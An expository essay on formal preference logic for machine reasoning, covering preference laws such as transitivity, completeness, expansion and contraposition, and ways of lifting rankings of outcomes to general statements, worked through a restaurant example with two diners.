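# Representing comparative preferences in formal logic for machine reasoning about values

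## What a preference statement says and what a machine needs from it

Preference logic studies comparisons of value: whether one thing is better than another, at least as good, or exactly as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparative evaluation held by a person or a group. A preference therefore differs from the statement "this is good", which compares nothing, and from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another. Logicians nevertheless use much the same formulas for preferences and impersonal comparisons.

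Philosophers built the first formal logics of preference in the middle of the twentieth century. Computer scientists took up the subject later, because a program that acts for someone, such as a shopping site, a travel planner or a household robot, has to work out which results that person prefers. People express their preferences in ordinary sentences, and most of the difficulty lies in translating those sentences into a form the program can calculate with.

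A waiter can act on the statement "I prefer fish to meat", but a program should be more careful. The speaker hasn't mentioned wine, and might choose meat if the only open bottle is a heavy red. The preference may hold on most days but not after a fish lunch. "Fish" also covers both grilled sole and yesterday's herring, and hardly anyone would choose the herring over every steak. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) quotes a similar example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant a round table compared with a square one of about the same height, wood, finish and price, but he didn't say so.

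### Four dinners and two diners

A small example makes the gaps easier to see. A restaurant offers two main courses, fish and meat, and two wines, white and red, so there are four possible dinners. Each dinner is an *outcome*, a description of how things turn out that settles every relevant feature. Logicians often call this a "possible world". Two customers rank the four dinners as follows.

| | Diner A | Diner B |
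|---|---|---|
| Best | fish-white | fish-white |
| Second | fish-red | meat-red |
| Third | meat-red | fish-red |
| Worst | meat-white | meat-white |

Both diners want white wine with fish and red wine with meat. The four possible dinners make six pairs, and the diners disagree only on whether fish with red wine is better than meat with red wine. Diner A cares more about the main course than the wine and so prefers the fish, while Diner B dislikes red wine with fish enough to switch to meat. Diner A's ranking has the same structure as a soup-and-wine example in Boutilier and colleagues' paper.

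Either diner might say "I prefer fish to meat". This is true of Diner A in the strongest sense, since A prefers every fish dinner to every meat dinner. Diner B's favourite dinner is a fish dinner, which is probably reason enough to say it, but B ranks fish-red below meat-red. If only red wine is available, a program that interprets the sentence the same way for both diners will serve one of them the wrong dinner.

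### The vocabulary of ranking

Formal work usually starts from one relation, *weak preference*, written A ≽ B and read "A is at least as good as B". The other relations are defined from it. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, A is strictly better than B, written A ≻ B; this is *strict preference*. If both hold, the person is *indifferent* between A and B, written A ∼ B. If neither holds, A and B are *incomparable*. These definitions imply that A ≻ B and B ≻ A cannot both hold, and that nothing is strictly better than itself.

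Two further properties matter most. A ranking is *transitive* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. Transitivity lets a program infer preferences it was not given. For example, three statements about neighbouring dinners in Diner A's ranking are enough to rank all six pairs. A ranking is *complete* if, for any A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds, so no pair is incomparable.

A relation that is transitive and *reflexive* (everything is at least as good as itself) is a *preorder*. If it is also complete, it is a *total preorder*. Both allow ties. Boutilier and colleagues define a preference ranking as a total preorder, while *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) uses a preorder and explicitly does not require completeness.

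Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because the person has no favourite in either case, but they can lead to different preferences when one option improves. Suppose a diner is indifferent between fish-red and meat-red, and the kitchen then improves the fish slightly. The diner prefers the improved fish dinner to the old one, which was as good as the meat dinner, so by transitivity the diner also prefers the improved fish dinner to the meat dinner. A diner who found the two dinners incomparable may still be unable to compare them after the improvement. A program that treats incomparable options as equally good will therefore infer preferences that don't follow from what the diner said.

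The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomparability into three kinds, according to whether and how it can be resolved. In the first, the person hasn't thought about the choice, and there is one answer to find. In the second, it could be resolved in more than one way, and nothing yet settles which. In the third, it can't be resolved because the goods are too unlike each other, as in the encyclopedia's example of a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. For a program, the practical difference is whether another question would help. It would help with a diner who hasn't yet read the menu, but a person asked again about the pyramids and the panda will give an answer only if they feel pushed into it.

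That kind of pushing is routine in machine learning. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the preference data used to align AI systems generally come from people who must pick one of two options and can't answer that the two don't compare. A perfectly rational person can then look erratic. The paper concludes that current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start". That seems too sweeping for the many pairs that people do rank, but the worry is sound for the others, because a forced answer looks like any other once it is in the data.

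Completeness is also often unnecessary for a decision. Someone choosing among five objects who knows that the first is better than each of the other four can choose it without ranking the rest.

### Comparing outcomes and comparing propositions

"Fish-white rather than meat-red" compares two outcomes, while "fish rather than meat" compares two *propositions*, statements that are true in some outcomes and false in others. Logicians treat a proposition as the set of outcomes in which it is true, so on this menu "fish" is the set containing fish-white and fish-red.

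In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, Doyle and Wellman (1994) show that other comparisons raise the same difficulty. "Abby is taller than Bob" is easy to check by measuring both people. "Danes are taller than Sicilians" is harder to check, because many Sicilians are taller than many Danes. The sentence is still useful despite these counterexamples, since a knitwear manufacturer can use it to decide where to ship the large sizes.

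Single outcomes exclude one another, since a diner eats only one of the four dinners, but two propositions can be true of the same outcome. A diner might say that getting the fish matters more than getting the white wine, and fish-white satisfies both sides of that comparison. The encyclopedia's example is a person who would rather have a dog than a cat. This may mean preferring a dog alone to a cat alone. If the person already owns a cat, it may instead mean preferring both animals to the cat alone.

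What a program can infer from a general sentence thus depends on how it interprets the sentence. Without ties, there are 24 ways to rank four dinners. If "I prefer fish to meat" means that every fish dinner is better than every meat dinner, four rankings remain, and Diner B's isn't among them. If it means only that the best dinner is a fish dinner, twelve remain, including both diners'. The usual approach starts with a ranking of single outcomes, the *betterness ordering*, and uses it to define preferences between propositions. Logicians call this step *lifting*, and there are many ways to do it.

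### Why the ranking can't simply be listed

With four dinners, the easiest solution is to skip the general sentences and have the diner write down the list. This quickly becomes impractical as features are added. The number of outcomes is the product of the numbers of values each feature can take, so every additional yes/no feature doubles it. Twenty such features (a starter or not, a window table or not, and so on) give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes and about 550 billion pairs. Transitivity lets the diner skip most of the pairs, but even the best sorting method can't guarantee a full ranking with fewer than about 19 million comparisons. At five seconds each, without a break, these would take roughly three years.

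The list would also go out of date. Doyle and Wellman note that the set of outcomes may be infinite and that the relevant criteria vary from problem to problem.

Economists usually replace the list with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B). Diner A's outcomes could be numbered 4, 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 12, 11 and 0, since only the order matters. People rarely supply a utility function. Brafman and Domshlak, in their tutorial *Preference Handling*, expect most people to find it harder to put a number on an outcome than to rank it, and they consider casual users such as online shoppers highly unlikely to make the effort. A more fundamental problem is that any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a utility function ranks even pairs of outcomes that the person can't compare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites experiments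 that found such gaps in people's preferences, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations of human preferences.

A function can be shorter than a list if it has the right structure. The simplest structure adds up a separate score for each feature, so twenty yes/no features need 40 numbers instead of more than a million. But Brafman and Domshlak explain that this makes every preference unconditional, so someone who likes milk in coffee must also like it in tea. Both diners rank fish-white above fish-red, which requires a higher score for white wine than for red. They also both rank meat-red above meat-white, which requires a higher score for red. Separate scores therefore can't represent either diner's preferences, even with only two features. People can, however, easily supply a conditional sentence such as "white if I'm having the fish", and a few of those may cover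 a great many outcomes.

### What the program has to answer

Suppose a diner has told the program that they prefer white wine to red with fish, and red to white with meat. In symbols, fish-white ≻ fish-red and meat-red ≻ meat-white. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four meals, six agree with both statements. A *completion* is a full ranking that agrees with everything the person has stated, and the program can test its conclusions against the completions.

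**Which of two outcomes is better?** Fish-white beats fish-red in all six completions, so the program can assert that it is better. Fish-white beats meat-red in some completions and loses in others, so the program should answer that the statements don't determine which is better. A program that always names a winner would get the first comparison right but make up an answer to the second. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), a set of tests for language models, is built around this distinction between questions that the given preferences settle and questions they leave undetermined.

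**Which outcome is best?** Finding the best outcome can be easier than comparing two. The two statements narrow the best dinner to fish-white or meat-red. If the kitchen runs out of fish, the program can choose meat-red, even if it knows little else about the preferences. Most real requests are for the best available outcome. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) lists finding the best outcome as one of three standard tasks, along with comparing two outcomes and ordering a set of outcomes to fit the statements, and describes comparing two outcomes as the most complex.

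**Are the statements consistent?** Suppose Diner A states the whole ranking, from fish-white down to meat-white, and later says that meat-white is better than fish-white. The statements now form a cycle, so by transitivity fish-white is better than itself, and no completion exists. If the program accepts whatever holds in every completion, it will now accept every comparison and its opposite. The program should therefore check for consistency before it answers any other question.

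As long as the statements hold without exception and stay consistent, a new one can only remove completions, so earlier conclusions still hold. For example, the program could ask the diner with six completions to compare fish-red and meat-red. If the diner prefers fish-red, only Diner A's ranking remains, and the program has the full ranking. If the diner prefers meat-red, five completions remain, including Diner B's ranking, and the program must ask more questions. If the diner withdraws a statement, some earlier conclusions may no longer hold.

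Brafman and Domshlak's list of queries also includes combining the preferences of several people and dividing goods among them. These tasks raise further problems but still start from rankings of outcomes.

### From the logic of "better" to artificial intelligence

The study of how preferences relate to one another goes back at least to the third book of Aristotle's *Topics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the modern subject to *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957), in which the Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén added symbols for "better" and "equally good" to ordinary propositional logic and proposed laws for them. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) gave a procedure for deciding whether a formula about preferences is a logical truth. Both philosophers were looking for general principles, and neither project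 involved machines.

Artificial intelligence researchers turned to preferences around 1990 because they were dissatisfied with goals. Planning programs of the time worked towards a goal, a condition that each outcome either meets or fails to meet. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, objected that a goal gives no reason to choose between two plans that both reach it, and no guidance when no plan does. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel on the way. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without. Wellman and Doyle proposed treating preferences between outcomes as basic and goals as a convenient approximation to them.

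In the same year Doyle and colleagues extended this treatment to comparisons between any two propositions. They wrote that formal theories of desire had been "conspicuously absent" from artificial intelligence and from philosophy. They overlooked Halldén and von Wright in philosophy, and by 1994 Doyle and Wellman had acknowledged that their earlier definition came very close to von Wright's. The computer scientists had arrived at much the same idea about thirty years after him, while looking for a way to program a planner.

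They added a concern with size and computation. The 2004 paper by Boutilier and colleagues introduced the CP-net, a compact notation for conditional preferences, along with procedures for using it to answer questions. More recent work uses language models to handle the sentences. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) found that the models it tested were unreliable when they searched for the best option on their own, but could translate stated constraints and preferences into code for a solver, a program that searches by exact methods. This approach still depends on a correct translation. If the model writes Diner B's "I prefer fish to meat" as a rule that every fish dinner beats every meat dinner, the solver will follow that rule exactly and choose the wrong dinner.

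## Choosing the laws that "better" must obey

Suppose a program has recorded that a diner prefers fish to meat. It can presumably infer that the diner doesn't prefer meat to fish. Can it also infer that the diner would sooner go without meat than without fish? Both inferences depend on the laws that "better" must obey, which somebody has to choose before the program runs. Halldén and von Wright each proposed a set, but later logicians didn't settle on either. Fifteen years after Halldén's book, von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, still saw little agreement about the basic laws and suspected that logicians were using one word for several concepts.

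### Two early systems

Below, p, q and r stand for propositions. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", → means "if ... then" and ↔ means "exactly when". Most of the debate concerns four laws.

| Law | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | p ≻ q → ¬(q ≻ p) | Nobody prefers fish to meat and also meat to fish. |
| Transitivity | (p ≻ q) ∧ (q ≻ r) → (p ≻ r) | Fish over meat and meat over pasta give fish over pasta. |
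| Conjunctive expansion | p ≻ q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p) | Preferring p to q is the same as preferring p without q to q without p. |
| Disjunctive distribution | p ≻ (q ∨ r) ↔ (p ≻ q) ∧ (p ≻ r) | Preferring fish to "meat or pasta" is the same as preferring fish to each. |

Halldén's Theory A contains the first three, along with laws for indifference, such as: if p ≻ q and q ∼ r, then p ≻ r. Von Wright adopted all four, with a longer distribution law that also covers "or" on the left, and added a fifth, amplification, which holds unrelated features fixed. (Readers who look up the formulas should know that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy misprints his transitivity law, with q ≻ r as the conclusion.)

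Expansion is easier to understand if we ask, as von Wright did, what a person would be willing to change. Suppose a diner prefers a starter to a dessert. If the set menu includes both and the kitchen has to drop one, the diner gives up the dessert. If it includes only the starter, the diner won't swap it for a dessert. If it includes only the dessert, the diner will swap it for a starter. If it includes neither, the diner would rather add the starter. In every case the diner prefers a meal with a starter and no dessert to a meal with a dessert and no starter.

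The laws can be used to derive new preferences from stated ones. Suppose a diner prefers having a starter to having none, and having no dessert to having one. Von Wright's procedure shows that this diner prefers a starter to a dessert, which by expansion means starter-only ≻ dessert-only. The first premise, with no dessert on either side, gives starter-only ≻ neither. The second, with no starter on either side, gives neither ≻ dessert-only. The conclusion follows by transitivity. Cvetković (1994), in *The Logic of Preference and Decision Supporting Systems*, turned von Wright's laws into a program that takes a list of preferences and works out which situation to choose.

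### Contraposition, and options that overlap

Expansion has a consequence that neither the diner nor the programmer may have expected. Apply it once to p ≻ q and once to ¬q ≻ ¬p:

1. p ≻ q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p)
2. ¬q ≻ ¬p ↔ (¬q ∧ ¬¬p) ≻ (¬p ∧ ¬¬q) ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p)

The right-hand sides match, so p ≻ q implies ¬q ≻ ¬p, which logicians call *contraposition*. Under this law, the answer to the opening question is yes, because anyone who prefers fish to meat must also prefer no meat to no fish. This is harmless when there are only two main courses, because "no meat" then means fish.

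The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa attacked both laws in 1966, with examples that Cvetković quotes. Their concern was intrinsic value, which in these examples depends on the pleasure or displeasure that a state of affairs entails. By that standard, "there are happy Americans" is better than "there are stones", since only the first entails any pleasure. But "there are no stones" isn't better than "there are no happy Americans", because neither entails pleasure or displeasure. Von Wright answered that such criticism had "failed to convince me". The example does depend on counting only what a statement guarantees and ignoring what it merely makes likely, which isn't how people usually compare, say, two dinners.

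But contraposition can also fail for ordinary dinners. Suppose a kitchen serves meat on eight nights in ten, fish on one and mushrooms on one. A diner who scores these 5, 6 and 0 prefers fish to meat. If there is no meat, fish and mushrooms are equally likely, and the average score is 3. If there is no fish, meat is eight times as likely as mushrooms, and the average is about 4.4. So the diner would rather hear that there is no fish than that there is no meat.

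One way to keep contraposition is to build it into the scoring. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who gave preference logic its first numerical semantics in the 1960s, considered scoring a proposition by its merit minus the merit of its negation. Negating a proposition then flips the sign of its score, which guarantees contraposition. With the averages above as merits, fish scores 6 − 4.4 = 1.6 and meat scores 5 − 3 = 2. The law holds, but the diner now counts as preferring meat. That seems a serious drawback, and it fits von Wright's suspicion, since the two scores measure different things and the diner meant only one of them.

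Expansion itself fails most clearly when one option includes the other. Suppose the diner says "I prefer tea with cake to tea". Let p be "tea with cake" and q be "tea". Then q ∧ ¬p is tea without cake, but p ∧ ¬q is tea with cake and without tea, which is impossible. Expansion has turned a sensible remark into a preference for an impossible state. If "prefers" means that every outcome on the left beats every outcome on the right, the new comparison is automatically true because there are no outcomes on the left. The opposite remark, "I prefer tea to tea with cake", is also true because its expansion has no outcomes on the right, which violates asymmetry.

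Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, tested von Wright's laws in a logic of their own and found that asymmetry held only if both options were possible, and transitivity only if the middle one was. Expansion held only from left to right, and they saw no place for it among the general laws of preference. They also report that Jennings (1967), in *Preference and choice as logical correlates*, judged expansion to be a principle of choice rather than of preference. This seems right about the starter and the dessert, since someone who has to choose between them will get only one, while someone who merely likes one more may be hoping for both.

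The usual reply is that the options must be stated precisely first. The tea drinker is comparing tea with cake to tea *without* cake. These exclude each other, so adding "and not the other" changes nothing and expansion becomes trivially true. Sven Ove Hansson's *Preferences and Alternatives* (1999) makes the general point that preferences aren't precise enough until someone specifies the set of alternatives. Hansson calls this insight trivial, but it is easy to forget when writing a program. The repair also shifts the work onto whoever specifies the options. If a program expands the earlier remark about preferring a dog to a cat, for example, it will offer to take away a cat that the owner may want to keep.

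Suzuki (2008), in *Preference Logic and Its Measurement-Theoretic Semantics*, built a logic on expected utility, which values a proposition by weighting its outcomes by their probabilities. Expansion, contraposition and distribution all failed as general laws, but Suzuki lists restricted versions of all three as holding when the options exclude each other. This is plainly correct for expansion, but for contraposition it is hard to reconcile with the mushroom menu, where fish and meat never come together and the law still fails if one values "no meat" by its average.

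### What "or" does to a preference

Van Benthem and colleagues defend distribution with the example of a traveller who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train. Surely, the argument goes, this traveller prefers flying to taking the bus and also prefers flying to taking the train. The law holds in their logic, but it is less reliable if "bus or train" means "one of these, and I don't know which".

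Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, finds it plausible that "p or q" lies between p and q in value. One of his definitions values it as a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. If a traveller gives the train 9 points, flying 6 and the bus 1, and best and worst have equal weight, then "bus or train" is worth 5 and the traveller prefers flying to it. Distribution would wrongly imply that the traveller also prefers flying to the train, and a booking program that relied on distribution would discard the traveller's favourite. Even more simply, the traveller prefers the train to "bus or train", so distribution would require the train to be better than itself.

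How good "bus or train" is depends on who picks. If the traveller picks, it is as good as the train, and anything better than it is better than both. But then the law fails when "or" is on the left, because this traveller prefers "bus or train" to flying, though not the bus to flying. In *Fundamental axioms for preference relations*, Bengt Hansson (1968) had already worked out what several such axioms imply and found the results too peculiar to accept. He concluded that preference distributes over "or" only in very restricted contexts, if ever. Suzuki's restricted law is correspondingly weak. If flying is at least as good as "bus or train", the law implies only that it is at least as good as one of them, without specifying which.

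The converse, which combines two separate preferences into one over the "or", is safer, provided the options on the right can't both occur. The same kind of step can fail with "and". Cvetković's example is a person who prefers winning $100 to winning $70, and $100 to $80, but not $100 to winning both smaller prizes, which total $150. Cvetković had a computer search for truth tables that would make "p is better than q" depend only on the truth values of p and q. In one four-valued logic there were 256 such tables, and all of them validated the bad inference about prizes. This is because "q and r" always has the same value as q or the same value as r in these tables, so they treat winning both prizes the same as winning one of them. A logic of preference needs something more than truth values, such as a ranking of outcomes.

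### Unnoticeable differences

Transitivity is the law programs rely on most and philosophers have disputed most. The classic objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses 1,000 cups of coffee. Cup 0 has no sugar, cup 1 has one grain, and so on up to cup 999. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference is transitive, the drinker is also indifferent between cup 0 and cup 999, but someone who dislikes sweet coffee prefers cup 0.

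A standard reply is to keep a number u(A) for each option A and add a threshold δ that a difference must exceed for a person to notice it. Then A ≻ B exactly when u(A) − u(B) > δ. If only differences of more than 50 grains are noticeable, the drinker is indifferent between cups 0 and 50 and between cups 50 and 51, but prefers cup 0 to cup 51, so indifference is no longer transitive. Strict preference is still transitive, since two noticeable differences in the same direction add up to a larger one.

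This fix works only along a single scale. The encyclopedia also describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 because its red ball is noticeably nicer and the other colours are too close to matter. In the same way, box 2 beats box 3 on green, and box 3 beats box 1 on blue, so strict preference goes round in a circle. Small differences are again the cause, because within each colour one ball is noticeably better than a second, while the third is indistinguishable from both. A dinner has many more features than a box of ornaments, so a program that ignores small differences feature by feature can produce such a circle from sensible tastes.

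Defenders of transitivity usually reply with the *money pump*. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she has a single preference over combinations of stamps and money, and that she will still pay for the next swap however often she has traded. A human collector would probably stop after the first round. An automated buyer that keeps no record of its trades largely meets both assumptions, so the argument is a greater concern for such software than for people.

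Others justify transitivity by the purpose of preferences, which is to guide choice. If A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the ranking can't guide a choice among the three. But Hansson, in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, shows that guiding a single choice requires much less than transitivity and completeness. These stronger laws are needed when the same ranking must also guide choices from smaller menus, as when a restaurant runs out of dishes during the evening. Most programs also have to make choices as their options change.

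A program that gives up transitivity can conclude almost nothing beyond what people have told it. To rank 1,000 wines, it would need an answer for each of the 499,500 pairs. With transitivity, 999 well-chosen answers could be enough. The program also can't represent the preferences with a utility function, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. A weaker law, *acyclicity*, forbids only cycles of strict preference but still guarantees that any finite menu contains an option that nothing else beats.

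### Pairs that won't line up

The coffee cups also show how completeness depends on which of Halldén's two senses of "equally good" is used. In the negative sense, which underlies his Theory B, two things are equally good if neither is better. Completeness is then true by definition, but the modeller still has to argue that indifference is transitive. In the positive sense, which underlies Theory A, two things are equally good if they compare alike with everything else. Indifference is then automatically transitive, but completeness may fail and has to be argued for. With the 50-grain threshold, for example, neither cup 0 nor cup 1 is better than the other, yet they aren't equally good in the positive sense, because cup 0 is better than cup 51 and cup 1 isn't.

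The small-improvement argument uses the earlier example of the improved fish to challenge completeness. Suppose a diner ranks neither fish-red nor meat-red above the other. The diner prefers the improved fish to the old one, but still can't rank it against the meat. Then neither of the original dinners was better, and they weren't equally good either.

There are at least two replies. The diner may not have thought hard enough, in which case there is an answer to find. Or a threshold may again explain the responses. With scores of 0 for the old fish, 0.75 for the meat and 1.5 for the improved fish, and a threshold of 1, the diner responds exactly as described, even though all three dinners sit on one scale. We can test this second reply, because in a threshold model, improving one of two options the diner can't choose between by more than twice the threshold always makes the improved option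 preferred. If the diner still can't choose after improvements far larger than that, a real gap is the better explanation. The encyclopedia's example of the death of a friend against the deaths of two acquaintances looks like such a gap, and slightly changing the circumstances wouldn't close it.

By 1972 von Wright was studying a single law that, together with asymmetry, implies transitivity. Cvetković gives it as p ≻ q → (p ≻ r) ∨ (r ≻ q): if p is better than q, any third thing is worse than p, better than q, or both. To derive transitivity, suppose p ≻ q and q ≻ r. By the law, p ≻ r or r ≻ q, and asymmetry excludes r ≻ q, so p ≻ r. But the law is too demanding for the cups. Cup 0 is better than cup 51, while cup 25 is neither noticeably worse than cup 0 nor noticeably better than cup 51. Von Wright's distinction between levels is more helpful. He took whole outcomes to be fully comparable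 but denied that preferences between general statements form a single ranking. For example, diner B ranks all four dinners but prefers neither fish to meat nor meat to fish in general.

Without completeness, a program can't represent a person's preferences with one utility function, but it can keep a set of functions and assert only the comparisons that hold under all of them. "Best" can also mean two different things. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other is better. Parent's *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* treats this distinction as one of the main choices in designing such deontic logics. If a diner can't compare fish-white with meat-red but ranks both above the rest, both are maximal and neither is optimal. A program that searches for an optimal dinner will find none, while one that searches for maximal dinners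 will find two. Hansson (2009), in *Preference-based choice functions*, proposes a way to derive reasonable choices even from preferences with gaps and cycles.

### When the wording matters

The discussion so far assumes that a preference depends on what a sentence describes, however the speaker words it. The proof of contraposition used this assumption in its second line, when it replaced ¬¬p with p. *Variants of Rescher's semantics for preference logic and some completeness theorems* (Van Dalen, 1974) presents a semantics without the assumption, which Van Dalen called "irrational". It gives each formula a place in a partial order of values, and "p is better than q" is true when p's place is above q's. Logically equivalent formulas can have different places, so "fish and white wine" may rank above "white wine and fish".

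The only laws of preference that hold in it are that nothing is better than itself and that strict preference is transitive. Van Dalen then added the other laws back in stages. The first stage gives equivalent formulas the same value. The next ranks all values in a single order, so a preference involving one option also applies to any option tied with it. The last uses real numbers and gives "not p" the negative of p's value, which leads back to Rescher and to contraposition. For each stage, he gave complete axioms and showed that an algorithm can decide which formulas are valid.

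A modeller might use the irrational version to describe people as they are. Survey answers often shift with the phrasing of a question, and a database that merges equivalent wordings on arrival will record the shift as a contradiction or hide it. Keeping the wordings separate lets the analyst examine the shift before merging them. The irrational version is a poor choice for giving advice, because a customer could change the recommendation by reordering the words of a request.

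### Matching the laws to the job

A sensible first question is whether the options can overlap, since that decides whether expansion is safe and strongly affects distribution. The remaining laws depend on whose preferences the program models and how it will use them. A wrong choice usually shows up in the program's behaviour.

| Law | Symptom of wrongly accepting it | Symptom of wrongly rejecting it |
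|---|---|---|
| Transitivity of strict preference | One circle in the data, and an option beats itself | Endless questions about pairs the program could have worked out |
| Transitivity of indifference | Black coffee ties with syrup after many tiny steps | Preferences don't carry over between interchangeable options |
| Completeness | Invented ties or winners | Long shortlists where the person has a clear favourite |
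| Expansion | Comparisons with impossible states; offers to remove the cat | No conclusion about "starter or dessert, not both" |
| Contraposition | Wrong advice about what to leave out | No advice about what to leave out |
| Distribution over "or" | The favourite disappears because it shared an "or" with something bad | "Fish rather than meat or pasta" gives no guidance when only pasta is left |
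| Same value for equivalent wordings | Real effects of phrasing look like contradictions | Rewording a request changes the recommendation |

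## From ranking single outcomes to comparing general statements

A program that has a diner's full ranking of the four dinners still needs a rule for deciding whether "white wine rather than red" is true of that diner. Diner A ranks fish-white first and meat-white last, with both red-wine dinners in between, so either answer is defensible. Choosing such a rule is called the *lifting problem*.

A ranking of single outcomes doesn't by itself determine how to compare general statements, each of which corresponds to a set of outcomes. A rule that extends the ranking to sets is called a lift. One natural constraint on lifts is that sets with a single member should compare as their members do, so "fish-white rather than meat-red" keeps its old meaning. Many lifts satisfy this constraint. *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) lists eighteen lifts from the literature.

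### Best cases and worst cases

The most common lifts use only "every" and "some". *Preference logic, conditionals and solution concepts in games* (van Benthem, van Otterloo and Roy, 2005) gives the example of someone who would rather have a raise than honours. This could mean that every situation with a raise is better than every situation with honours, or only that for each situation with honours, there is a better one with a raise.

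In the table below, a p-outcome is an outcome in which p is true, and a q-outcome is one in which q is true. The letter u stands for a p-outcome and v for a q-outcome. The last column gives a shortcut that works when the ranking is complete and the sets of p-outcomes and q-outcomes are both finite and non-empty.

| Lift | p is preferred to q when | In symbols | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-all | every p-outcome is better than every q-outcome | ∀u ∀v: u ≻ v | worst p ≻ best q |
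| All-some | for every q-outcome there is a better p-outcome | ∀v ∃u: u ≻ v | best p ≻ best q |
| Worst-case | every p-outcome is better than some q-outcome | ∀u ∃v: u ≻ v | worst p ≻ worst q |
| Egli-Milner | all-some and worst-case both hold | ∀v ∃u: u ≻ v, and ∀u ∃v: u ≻ v | best p ≻ best q, and worst p ≻ worst q |
| Some-some | some p-outcome is better than some q-outcome | ∃u ∃v: u ≻ v | best p ≻ worst q |

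Each lift also has a weak version, with ≽ in place of ≻. The Egli-Milner order comes from the mathematical study of what computer programs mean. Shi and Sun's *Logic of Convex Order* (2021) gives axioms for it over complete rankings.

The next table applies the lifts to the two diners. Diner A ranks the dinners fish-white, fish-red, meat-red, meat-white, and Diner B swaps the middle two. The last column shows how many of the 24 possible rankings of four dinners make "fish over meat" true.

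| Lift | A: fish over meat | A: white over red | A: red over white | B: fish over meat | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-all | yes | no | no | no | 4 |
| All-some | yes | yes | no | yes | 12 |
| Worst-case | yes | no | yes | yes | 12 |
| Egli-Milner | yes | no | no | yes | 8 |
| Some-some | yes | yes | yes | yes | 20 |

"Fish over meat" is true of Diner A under every lift, since even A's worse fish dinner beats the better meat dinner. "White over red" fails under all-all because meat-white loses to both red-wine dinners, but it holds under all-some because fish-white beats both of them. Under the worst-case lift, Diner A prefers red, the opposite of the all-some result. Under Egli-Milner, "white over red" fails because meat-white doesn't beat any red-wine dinner. "Red over white" fails too, so white and red are incomparable although A ranks all four dinners.

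On this menu, Egli-Milner seems closest to how the diners would talk. Under it, "fish over meat" holds for both of them and "white over red" holds for neither, which is reasonable for people who want white only with fish.

Some-some is too permissive to count as a preference. Diner A's ranking satisfies it both for white over red and for red over white, so it is not asymmetric. It is not transitive either, because A prefers meat to white wine in this sense (meat-red beats meat-white) and white wine to fish (fish-white beats fish-red), but no meat dinner beats any fish dinner. Some-some is mainly useful for finding exceptions, since if some meat dinner beats some fish dinner, then "fish over meat" is false in the all-all sense.

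These definitions also clear up some of the earlier dispute about "or". Under all-some, preferring fish to "meat or pasta" is the same as preferring fish to each, because there must be a better fish dish for every meat or pasta dish. Preferring "fish or pasta" to meat doesn't split this way, because the better dish may always be fish. Under the worst-case lift, "or" splits on the left but not on the right. Under all-all, it splits on both sides. Van Benthem and colleagues attribute the all-all lift, with other things held equal, to von Wright.

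### Endless menus and incomplete rankings

The shortcuts fail if there are infinitely many outcomes or if the ranking leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Halpern (1997), in *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures*, developed a version of all-some that handles both cases. The paper is about "more likely" rather than "better", but the two orderings have much the same formal properties.

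Suppose a prize can be any whole number of dollars. For every prize there is a bigger one, so plain all-some makes "winning a prize" better than itself. Halpern's definition adds two conditions. p is preferred to q when p has at least one outcome and, for every q-outcome v, there is a p-outcome u such that u ≻ v *and no q-outcome is better than u*. The second condition rules out the prize result, because there is always a bigger prize than u. The first prevents an impossible option from being better than itself. Any possible option is now preferred to an impossible one and never the reverse, so asymmetry holds in the cases where it failed under all-all.

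Gaps in the ranking cause a different problem. Suppose a diner can't compare fish-red with meat-red. Under weak all-some, "red wine" is at least as good as fish-red, since it includes fish-red. But fish-red isn't at least as good as "red wine", because it isn't at least as good as meat-red. If the program uses the usual definition of strict preference, "at least as good, but not the other way round", the diner strictly prefers "red wine" to fish-red. Yet the diner prefers no red-wine dinner to fish-red. Halpern's definition avoids this by requiring a strictly better outcome. With a complete ranking, the two methods agree.

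Most of the resulting logic comes from one axiom:

((p ∨ q) ≻ r) ∧ ((p ∨ r) ≻ q) → p ≻ (q ∨ r)

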